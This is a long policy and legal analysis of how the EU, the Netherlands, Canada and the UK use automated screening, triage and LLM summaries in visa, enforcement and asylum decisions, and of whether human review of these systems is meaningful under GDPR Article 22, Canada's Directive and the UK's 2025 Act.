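On paper, a person makes every decision to refuse in both systems. Whether the law will treat these refusals as human decisions depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It entitles people not to have software alone, including software that profiles them, take a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A nearly identical rule applies to EU bodies such as Frontex.

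Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 banned such decisions or merely let people object to them. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) explains that the Court of Justice settled the question in *SCHUFA*, where it held that the article prohibits them in principle, subject to its exceptions.

SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of that data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision about her loan. A court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, as Noguera recounts in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*.

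In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract with the person. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but it would owe her nothing under Article 22.

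The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the right not to face solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. The proposal would keep the exception for decisions that the law authorises, which is the exception that matters most for border systems. This proposal was separate from the AI Act amendments that legislators adopted in July 2026. Mike's paper, published in June 2026, still describes Article 22 in its original form.

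The *SCHUFA* reasoning fits ETIAS fairly well. One body's system profiles the cook and another body decides on her permit, perhaps without knowing which statistics lie behind the rule that flagged her. The Central Unit's staff check the hit in between, but only to confirm that her data match the rule. It is unclear how strongly the national unit draws on the hit. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If national units refused 95 out of every 100 applicants flagged by a screening rule, the hit would look much like a decision, but if they refused only 10, it would look more like a reason to examine the application.

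Outsiders may not be able to work out that percentage. The Central Unit must publish yearly figures on permits issued automatically, applications processed manually and refusals, including the legal grounds for refusal. But Article 7 does not require it to report how many refused applicants had triggered a screening rule, and a refusal for "illegal immigration risk" could instead be based on an old overstay.

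Gugliotta and Elbi (2024), in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, go further than the Court. They argue that Article 22 should prohibit decisions in which a human takes part but contributes nothing meaningful. They worry that caseworkers will gradually question ETIAS and VIS recommendations less, until automated processing that legislators designed to support officials ends up making the decisions without anyone having chosen this.

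This reading fits the article's purpose and closes a loophole, because an official who agrees with every flag still satisfies the letter of Article 26(6). Proving that an official does this is difficult, but the regulation helps by requiring the system to log the time of each operation and the staff member who assessed the risk. An auditor could therefore find out that someone had refused forty flagged applicants in an hour.

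If a court treated a hit as an automated decision, that alone would not make ETIAS illegal, because EU law authorises it. The question would then be whether its safeguards were suitable. An applicant would also have a stronger claim to an explanation. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about an Austrian credit score (C-203/22), that people can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. These rights also help travellers because they do not depend on whether a screening rule is complicated enough to count as AI.

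### The Dutch visa scores

The Dutch foreign ministry began scoring applicants for short-stay visas in 2015. The newspaper NRC and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports revealed this in April 2023, using leaked documents. The system had profiled millions of people by nationality, gender and age, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog summons foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023). It automatically moved those it rated "high risk" to an "intensive track", which could mean long delays.

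The ministry's own data protection officer, who checks that it uses data lawfully, had warned of possible ethnic discrimination and, according to FTN News, advised it to "immediately stop profiling". The ministry did not stop, and the system was still running when the story broke, according to DutchNews.nl's *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023). The Dutch privacy regulator then summoned the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, to explain the system in person.

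The ministry's natural defence is that officials decide. The system's name, which translates as "information supported decision making", also implies this. Thailandblog's *"Be careful with this visa application" warns the algorithm*, a summary of the NRC article, describes software that advised an official on whether he could simply issue the visa.

That defence applies to the final decision but not to the choice of track, which the software made by itself. Under the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", so sending someone to the intensive track could count as an automated decision if the effects were serious enough. A delay of a few days probably would not be serious enough, but one that made someone miss a funeral might be.

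Closer scrutiny can also change the result, even if the official ignores the score. Many honest applications contain a gap in a bank statement or a date that doesn't match. An official who spends five minutes on a file may miss it, while one who spends an hour will probably find it and may refuse the visa. Two applicants with equally imperfect papers can then get different decisions because of their nationality, even if each official judges the case on its merits.

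The published reports do not establish how often this happened, or how often officials disagreed with the scores. They give better evidence of how the ministry managed the screening. For years it sorted applicants by nationality, gender and age without telling the public, and it continued after its own adviser told it to stop. ETIAS also relies on advisers, and its Fundamental Rights Guidance Board will have no more power to stop a screening rule than the Dutch adviser had. But the board's annual report will be public, so it should not take a leak for people to learn that a warning was ignored.

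### What an applicant can find out and contest

Most of the safeguards so far are duties that officials owe to their own institutions. Fewer are rights that the cook from Recife holds herself, and those depend on how far her application gets.

| What happens | What she learns | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Central Unit deletes a false hit | That she has a permit | Travel |
| The national unit wants more information | Which documents to send, but not necessarily why | Reply within ten days |
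| Another state objects | Nothing until the refusal | Nothing until the refusal |
| The national unit refuses | The legal ground and which unit refused | Appeal in that country, or apply again |
| The unit issues a permit but recommends a second-line check | That she has a permit | Answer questions at the border |

Article 37 lists the European Union's grounds for refusal, such as "poses an illegal immigration risk". The refusal notice must state the ground in a way that enables an applicant to appeal. If it only repeats those words, she can't tell whether a screening rule flagged her, a database confused her with someone else or the official disbelieved her documents, and each of these calls for a different reply. The official's reasons should be in her file. She can request her data, and a good lawyer would argue that a notice without the reasons does not enable her to appeal.

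The file may contain no reasons if another state objected, because Article 39(4) then exempts the national unit from adding them. The Court of Justice dealt with the same problem for visas in 2020, after the Netherlands refused two applicants because of objections from Hungary and Germany (C-225/19 and C-226/19). It held that a refusal must name the objecting state and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. The applicant can then challenge the objection in the state that made it. The same principle ought to apply to ETIAS, though a traveller could then have to bring legal proceedings in two foreign countries.

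An appeal can also correct some errors more easily than others. The cook can prove that a stolen passport was never hers, or produce her employment contract if the official doubted that she would go home. But to show that the screening rule was bad, she would need the statistics behind it, which Article 37 does not guarantee her. Her lawyer can cite the Court's ruling on passenger data, which lets judges see the criteria.

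For most refused applicants, an appeal will cost more than the trip. Applying again is cheaper, and Article 37(4) forbids automatically refusing someone because of an earlier refusal. But the earlier refusal triggers a hit in the automated screening, so an official must review the new application. Applicants can also complain to a data protection authority, whose contact details the refusal notice must include. This may be the better way to challenge a bad screening rule, because the authority can examine thousands of files, while applicants can see only their own.

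A traveller with a flagged permit has the least information and recourse. Only border authorities can see the flag, and she has no refusal to appeal against because she got the permit she asked for. She may discover that something is wrong when an officer in Hamburg takes her out of the queue. The system removes the flag once the officer has checked her and recorded her entry, so it should not affect her next visit.

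## Canada's visa triage: automated approvals and human refusals

Canada has used approve-only automation for visitor visas since 2018, whereas ETIAS has yet to issue a permit. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) lets software approve part of an application and leaves every refusal to an officer. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across the department's programmes.

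The department began with two triage models, for online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated both and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

### How the software sorts applications

Suppose a retired teacher in Dhaka wants to visit her daughter in Winnipeg. To get a visa, she must be both eligible and admissible. Her eligibility depends largely on whether she will leave Canada at the end of her stay. She is admissible if no security concern or criminal record bars her. The software can approve only her eligibility.

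The triage system uses two sets of rules, according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on government records about the model for applications from China. The software first applies the "Officer Rules", which officers in Beijing wrote using statistics, trends and past cases. It then applies the "Model Rules", which a statistics program produced by trying millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and keeping those that were reliably associated with an approval or a refusal.

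The Model Rules form a decision tree, a series of either-or questions that sorts each application into exactly one group. The department keeps the questions secret to prevent fraud, but they might include whether the teacher has visited Canada before. If officers approved nearly everyone in her group in the past, the software can approve her eligibility too. The software therefore predicts what an officer would decide, and an officer could be wrong about whether she would go home.

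The records describe three tiers of applications: low-risk for automatic approval, and medium-risk and high-risk for officers. The department now calls applications "routine" or "complex" instead, and gives people who received a Canadian visa in the past ten years as an example of routine applicants. For some other programmes, the software can approve the whole application, as ETIAS will. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what each tool does.

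| Application | What software can do alone | What an officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, routine | Approve eligibility | Admissibility and the final decision |
| Visitor visa, not routine | Sort and assign the file | Eligibility, admissibility and the final decision |
| Electronic travel authorisation | Approve the whole application | Cases the software does not approve |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (a temporary measure) | Approve the whole application | Cases the software does not approve |

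An officer who checks a routine applicant's admissibility can also overturn the software's eligibility decision, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*.

IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility assessments are 87 per cent faster for routine applicants. That figure excludes other applicants and covers only one step, so the total wait may shrink by much less. In an online discussion among applicants, one person reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390.

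### What the officers see

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found in the department's published impact assessment that officers do not see the triage rules or the software's analysis of an application. The EU AI Act does nearly the opposite by requiring that an officer be able to understand a high-risk system's output. Hiding the output prevents officers from deferring to it, but also from correcting it or noticing that the software keeps sending them the wrong people.

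The result is also hard to hide completely from officers. If routine applications reach them with eligibility already approved, an officer who receives an application without that approval can guess that the software did not consider it routine. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which is sensible but suggests that they can often tell how the software sorted an application.

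Another tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed fraud. The department uses these patterns to select new applications for further verification. The department says the tool does not automatically flag files, and that its results do not go directly to the officers who decide. The two-step process, with a human in the loop, is meant to stop officers from refusing people just because software selected them. An officer might still become suspicious of an applicant after learning that colleagues had been checking her documents.

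### Who must make the decision?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the general rules for federal departments. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, and the answers place the system at one of four levels:

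- Level I: little or no impact.
- Level II: moderate impact, usually reversible and short-lived.
- Level III: high impact that is difficult to reverse.
- Level IV: very high impact that is irreversible.

A system at level I or II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but at level III and above, a person must make the final decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says these rules also cover software that only assists an officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid them by adding an official.

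IRCC rated its visitor-visa triage at level II, so the Directive does not require that a human make the decision to refuse the teacher's visa. Nor does section 186.1 of Canada's immigration act, which lets automated systems make decisions. IRCC's promise that only officers refuse applications is its own policy, and a future government could drop it without changing the act. The government would first have to update the impact assessment, and a tool that refused people might well be rated above level II.

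The level II rating is open to question. In the assessment, the department says the system has "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because it automates only favourable decisions. Das and colleagues contrast this with the case of a pregnant applicant on Reddit who wanted her parents with her when she gave birth. Officers had already refused them once. She could apply again, but a visa that arrived after the birth would not give her the help she needed. The department's reasoning largely leaves out how waiting affects people the software does not approve.

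The outside review was also limited. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model in 2018, before the Directive took effect, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the Directive. The reviewers mostly assessed the modelling method, which they praised, and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That was a good choice because staff can read a decision tree and find a bad rule, though applicants gain less from it because they cannot see the rules.

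The Secretariat has amended the Directive several times. It drafted further changes in November 2024, with publication planned for late spring 2025. The immigration department's 2026 strategy also promises to keep a human in the loop and never to let AI systems run autonomously. The automatic travel authorisations do not necessarily break that promise, because they use rules written by officers, which the department does not count as AI, though a traveller would be unlikely to notice the difference.

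The department also bars officers from using generative AI to help decide applications. But New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* cites a March 2026 Toronto Star report that the department refused a permanent residence applicant after an AI-assisted review invented details of her job duties.

### Chinook and the two-minute file

Much of the public argument about automated visas in Canada has been about a different tool, Chinook, which the department has used since 2018. Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and displays information from the department's slow case management system in a spreadsheet, so that an officer can see many applications on one screen and complete some steps in batches.

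Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), and the department denies that it makes officers less thorough. The claim about AI seems right. But Chinook affects how long officers spend on an application and how they explain a refusal, and human supervision depends on both.

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal department figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. The figure is second-hand, and if it is an average, it may include routine applications that need only a quick admissibility check. If officers spend roughly that long on the other applications too, few can be reading the bank statements, employment letters and family documents that applicants spend weeks collecting.

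Chinook can also generate refusal notes from standard wording. When officers open the program, they see a message that it does not replace reviewing documents and that they should write an individual note if the standard one does not reflect their reasons. But an officer with a long queue has an incentive to ignore this advice, because the standard note is quicker.

Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He thought this raised doubts about whether anyone had properly reviewed the application. But the timestamps could also match if an officer had read the application earlier and Chinook then recorded the reasons and the result together.

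Officers can also set up "risk indicators" and "local word flags" in Chinook to find applications that may be of concern. These flags need no machine learning, but an officer who sees one may read the application more suspiciously, as they might after seeing a risk score. The department lists Chinook's impact assessment as "in progress".

### What the Federal Court asks

Several applicants have asked Canada's Federal Court to overturn refusals that officers made with Chinook. The court applies the test from *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, under which a decision is reasonable if its reasoning is coherent and the facts and law justify it. The applicant has to show that the refusal was unreasonable, and the judge will not normally reweigh the evidence.

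*Canada Study Permit Litigation* (Christian, 2022) reports that the department hoped the court would approve Chinook in *Ocran*, but it did not. Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to study business in Calgary, and her uncle there had agreed to pay. An officer in Shanghai refused her a permit, partly because her study plan "does not appear reasonable". The Federal Court (2022) upheld the refusal. The judge accepted that the officer had not explained this conclusion, but said that visa officers do not have to give detailed reasons.

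Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, challenged the software more directly. He argued that Chinook had used AI to reach the decision on his work permit. In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) found that an officer had made the decision. The judge said he had to determine whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He also said that AI had assembled the officer's input, which made no difference under his test but contradicts the department's account of Chinook.

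Later judges have taken the same approach. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe four of these cases:

- ***Raja* (2023).** The applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important.
- ***Safarian* (2023).** The officer's notes consisted largely of standard wording. The judge said that such wording is not always improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical.
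- ***Khosravi* (2023).** The applicant had explained her study plan and career change in detail, and the officer's reasons did not properly respond. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.
- ***Mehrara* (2024).** The officer doubted the applicant's career plan without dealing with her evidence for it. The court set the refusal aside, but again did not blame Chinook.

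One advantage of this test is that Ms Mehrara could win without understanding Chinook. She only had to show that the officer had not answered her evidence. Another is that it requires officers to respond to an applicant's reasons, which matters under the dignity argument.

But the test does not establish whether anyone thought about the application. Suppose an officer spends ninety seconds on the teacher's file and picks a standard note that happens to fit the facts. The court could uphold his decision and overturn one by a colleague who read every page but explained himself badly. Judges presume that an officer has considered all the evidence, and an applicant who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

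That can be difficult if the department has deleted the records. In *Mehrara*, the judge did not think the Chinook material was necessary to decide the case, but cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice, especially where there are risk indicators. According to Meurrens Law, the department also deleted the triage reports in a 2021 pilot for spousal applications after officers had used them.

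Triage is even harder to challenge. A court reviews the officer's refusal, but the officer knows nothing about the sorting decision, so he will not mention it in his reasons. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to contest the classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage affected their case.

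Applicants do now learn more about the refusal itself. Since 29 July 2025, IRCC has sent officers' notes with most refusals of temporary visas and permits, although it may remove sensitive parts (*Explaining application refusals*, 2025). This should save people from guessing why they were refused. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit user who asked "Is this not enough?" after a friend with C$1,500 for a four-hour stopover in Canada received a refusal letter saying his finances were insufficient.

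Das and colleagues collected the posts they studied in September 2025, so most of the posts probably predate the change. Only about 5 per cent of the roughly 3,200 posts came from groups specific to visitor visas, and people who are refused have more reason to post. The study is therefore good evidence of how some applicants try to make sense of a refusal, but weak evidence of how common their problems are. The new notes will help applicants only if officers explain what was wrong, because an officer who uses Chinook's standard wording gives the applicant the same text sooner.

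### Does approve-only automation protect applicants?

Approve-only software cannot refuse an applicant because it misread her bank statement. If it wrongly approves her eligibility, the mistake is in her favour, and an officer can still reverse it. Automation may also help applicants whose cases are not routine, as long as officers can spend the time it saves on those cases. These applicants gain little if the department uses that time to process more applications or employ fewer officers.

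The department points out that the software never recommends a refusal. It also says that officers still approve most of the non-routine applications for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. These points are a fair answer to the concern that the slower tiers amount to automatic refusal.

But sorting changes the mix of applications that officers see. In a hypothetical example, officers would approve 80 of every 100 applicants and refuse 20. If the software removes 50 whom officers would have approved, the remaining 50 include all 20 refusals, and an officer who used to refuse one applicant in five now refuses two in five. The applicants are no less trustworthy than before, but the officer may start to expect problems and look harder for them. As with the Dutch visa scores, closer scrutiny can then turn a small flaw into a refusal.

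Past refusals also affect who is left in that pile. Suppose officers used to approve 97 per cent of applicants from one city but only 85 per cent from another, because they distrusted people from the second city for no good reason. If the software approves eligibility only where the past approval rate is at least 95 per cent, only applicants from the first city qualify. The software reproduces the old prejudice even though it never refuses anyone. The department compares the software's results with those of full human review, but this test would not reveal the problem, because the prejudice came from the human decisions.

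Officers could gradually correct such a pattern, since the department updates its models with newer decisions. Fairer decisions would raise the second city's approval rate until it qualified. But the rate would fall if officers became more suspicious of applications in the slower tiers.

Canada's study-permit figures suggest that past visa decisions are not a neutral source of rules. In 2022 a parliamentary committee looked into study permits for French-speaking Africans, whose approval rate had fallen as low as 27 per cent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor, according to New Canadian Media. By 2023 the rate was 34 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for English-speaking Africans. The department sorts study permits using rules written by officers, so these figures do not show that the visitor-visa models are biased.

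Petra Molnar and Lex Gill warned in *Bots at the Gate*, a 2018 University of Toronto report, that automated systems could reproduce discrimination in an area of law where officials have wide discretion and many of the people affected have little power to object. They wanted the government to disclose the systems it used, set up an independent body to oversee them, and stop introducing new ones until it had binding standards.

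The government has since adopted the Directive, and the immigration department says it has published more impact assessments than any other federal body. Rather than pause, however, the department extended triage to visitor-visa applicants from every country. Its key oversight body is a committee of its own senior executives. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review comparable to the 2022 inquiry has yet examined whether the newer triage system treats groups of applicants unequally.

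## The United Kingdom: enforcement recommendations and asylum summaries reviewed by officials

Britain withdrew its visa triage tool in 2020, while Canada expanded a similar one. But Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, now uses other software for work in which a mistake can do more harm. One program suggests which migrants enforcement staff should deal with next. Two others summarise asylum interviews and country information for the caseworkers who decide claims. When critics object, the Home Office answers that officials take every decision.

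### The visa algorithm that Britain withdrew

The Home Office's "streaming tool" rated each visa application green, amber or red. Nationality counted towards the rating, and applicants from countries on a secret list were more likely to be rated red. Officers examined red applications more closely and refused them more often, but an officer made every final decision.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, challenged the tool. They argued that it discriminated by race and that its past results influenced its later ones. ETIAS faces the same risk of feedback if it treats past refusals as evidence. In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to withdraw the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* attributes the withdrawal to the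 threat of litigation. No judge ruled on whether an officer's final decision can make up for a biased rating.

### IPIC: whose case comes next

Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns on surveillance, spent a year requesting documents about another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office has used IPIC widely since 2019–20, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, gives more details in its *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a request for IPIC documents.

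Suppose a man in Leeds has lost his appeal to stay in Britain and is living on immigration bail, with a GPS tag on his ankle. Home Office staff write "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. A rule might select people who have no appeal left, hold a valid passport and are well enough to travel. The IPIC program applies the rule to as many records as possible, managers narrow the results to suit their priorities, and IPIC lists the remaining people in order. If the man is on the list, IPIC recommends an action for staff to consider.

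An official then accepts the recommended action as appropriate or rejects it. Nothing happens to the man until staff also enter the action in the department's main casework system, so IPIC keeps a human in the loop.

The tool draws on records of detention, health and vulnerabilities, and on data from GPS tags. Privacy International notes that in thousands of cases, officials' records have shown the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who checks a recommendation against the same records may not notice such an error.

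Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC recommends. Training materials that the charity obtained mention deportations, immigration bail conditions, and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit took full effect. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use IPIC for decisions on applications to enter or stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions.

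Both accounts could be accurate, because a program can recommend that someone review the man's tag without recommending whether to keep it. The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation and did not think the training guide showed a wider use. But Privacy International says the Home Office still refuses to list the actions IPIC recommends, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

Some of what the official sees is also secret. The Home Office at first refused to describe it, then released user guides with some passages blacked out. It argued that migrants could avoid removal if they knew which factors caseworkers consider, such as barriers to action in their case. The official may well see such facts about the man in Leeds, but the public cannot judge whether they are enough for the official to spot a bad recommendation.

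### Why rejecting takes more effort than accepting

Officials have to explain why they reject an IPIC recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International also found that officials have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than to do the reverse.

Suppose an official has 60 recommendations to review in a day and doubts 12 of them. Accepting one takes a click, while explaining a rejection takes five minutes. He is free to reject all 12, but the explanations would take an hour and delay his other work. If he rejects only the five worst, he saves 35 minutes, and seven people's cases go forward despite his doubts.

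The resulting low rate of rejected recommendations will make the software's rules look more accurate than they are, and the people who maintain the rules will never hear about the doubts the official kept to himself.

The Home Office has a reasonable case for asking staff to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, because those reasons can reveal faulty rules. It also told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Staff also have to do some work when they accept a recommendation, because they must enter the action in another system. But they do this after deciding, and targets for finishing cases could still push them to accept. The Home Office could remove most of the imbalance by asking for a sentence of reasons either way, though it would lose some of the time that IPIC saves.

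### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses it using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official notes on applicants' home countries.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots of both tools between May and December 2024. Some caseworkers used a tool while others worked as usual, and both groups logged information about each case. The Home Office chose units based on availability, so they may not have been typical.

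| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |

The summaries cut transcript review time by 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

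Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 23 per cent of users, apparently six out of 26, were not fully confident in the summaries they received. With so few users, the true share could be much higher or lower. Confidence in the search tool was higher. Among survey respondents, 79 per cent were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5 per cent were not.

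The Home Office also reviewed a sample of the finished decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tools. Specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so for the summaries this suggests only that caseworkers do no worse with ones that an expert has approved. Almost all the summaries that caseworkers use today have had no such check. The caseworkers the Home Office interviewed said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people often cannot tell what has influenced them.

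### What a caseworker cannot find in a summary

Suppose an Ethiopian woman says on page 12 of her transcript that the police detained her for two days, and on page 38 that they came looking for her after she had fled. The AI summary mentions the detention but omits the later visit. If it had changed two days to two months, her caseworker could have found the mistake by checking page 12, but nothing in the summary directs him to page 38. Every sentence in the summary is true, but together they suggest that the police lost interest in her after releasing her. He might therefore refuse her claim on the ground that she is no longer in danger.

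Some pilot users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider. Source links would make it quicker to check what a summary contains, but they would not help a caseworker find the visit on page 38 if the summary leaves it out. He would have to read the transcript, which in theory he still does, because the Home Office says that the tool does not replace any stage of the process.

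But as Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, the 23 minutes would otherwise be spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces that review. This is mostly right. A caseworker who read the transcript carefully a month ago may just need a reminder, and some pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. But a caseworker who has never read the transcript probably saves time by skipping parts of it.

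The woman is best placed to notice that the summary omits the visit. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth notes that they never see the summary. Sending it to her or her lawyer before the decision would be a fairly easy way to catch omissions, although she would need time to reply.

### What happened after the pilots

The Home Office gave all asylum caseworkers the search tool in July 2025 and the summaries in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, gives these dates and identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but a caseworker who read only the summary still could not tell what it left out.

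Home Office specialists checked 203 asylum summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 of them, or 22 per cent. At a second stage they looked at 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15 per cent of the original sample, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the specialists applied a different test. A live summary fails if it does not help a caseworker get to know the case, or if it scores badly for consistency. The marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary omits the most important facts. Illingworth found that a bad relevance score cannot make a summary fail, so the Ethiopian woman's summary could pass.

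Open Rights Group says the specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced in those months. That figure is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries, derived from the number of cases the Home Office handles, and some of those cases may not have needed a summary. But even if there were only 7,000, the specialists checked fewer than 3 per cent. The search tool has no equivalent check. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool.

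The national figures do not show the promised increase in speed either. Open Rights Group calculated that caseworkers made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 per cent. Changes in staffing or policy could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tools slow caseworkers down.

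### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

British law used to restrict solely automated decisions much as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with a looser one, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

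An organisation may now let software take most decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, as long as it provides four safeguards. It must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest the decision.

A stricter rule covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Software may make these decisions without human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented, or if a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

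The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but it allows ministers to make regulations about it. With Parliament's approval, a government could use this power to declare that its own review procedures count as meaningful.

The ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, is more specific. Under it, reviewers should weigh a recommendation against all available data and other relevant factors rather than apply it routinely, and they should have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO said in 2025 that it would update its guidance on automated decisions.

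### Does the review of IPIC pass the test?

Officials have the authority to reject an IPIC recommendation. The ICO also accepted in 2024 that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool and does no profiling. But the ICO was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold documents. It relied on the department's explanation and user guides, and did not investigate how carefully staff review recommendations.

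Privacy International raised that issue with the ICO in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* argues that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may therefore be solely automated. The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, another algorithm the Home Office uses in immigration enforcement.

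The Home Office's weakest point is that staff can accept a recommendation without explaining why. Under the ICO's guidance, officials may need to show that they assessed the recommendation, and an acceptance without reasons shows only that someone clicked to accept it. The Home Office could provide this evidence by publishing how long officials spend on each recommendation and having someone recheck a sample, as an auditor could for passenger data.

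It could also argue that choosing whose case to consider next is not a significant decision. If another official reads the Leeds man's whole file before ordering his removal, that official's involvement is meaningful, however little thought a colleague gave to the recommendation. This argument is good if IPIC only suggests a review, but much weaker if an accepted recommendation leads straight to a harmful step. The secrecy about what IPIC recommends makes it hard to know which is true. If the human review failed the test, the stricter rule could apply, because IPIC uses health data.

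### Do the summaries pass?

A caseworker who assesses a claim, writes the reasons and signs the decision is involved in it. Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, went further in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (2026), saying that because the summary tool keeps a human in the loop, caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. The tool does not recommend granting or refusing asylum, but nothing in its design prevents a caseworker from reading only the summary and then writing a refusal.

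Suppose the Ethiopian woman's caseworker thinks about the summary for an hour and then does this. A court might find his involvement meaningful because he made the judgement himself, even though he never learned about the police visit. She has a better argument under the ICO's guidance, which calls for reviewers to consider all the available data. On that reading, the Home Office would have to show that he had read the transcript.

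Other areas of law may suit her better. In a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026, lawyers say the Home Office may breach data protection law if it denies applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries. They also raise procedural fairness and equality law, and think their opinion could help applicants challenge decisions, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. The lawyers were working for a campaign group, but their arguments rest on duties that the Home Office owes even when a person makes the decision, so the woman would not have to prove how much thought her caseworker gave to the case.

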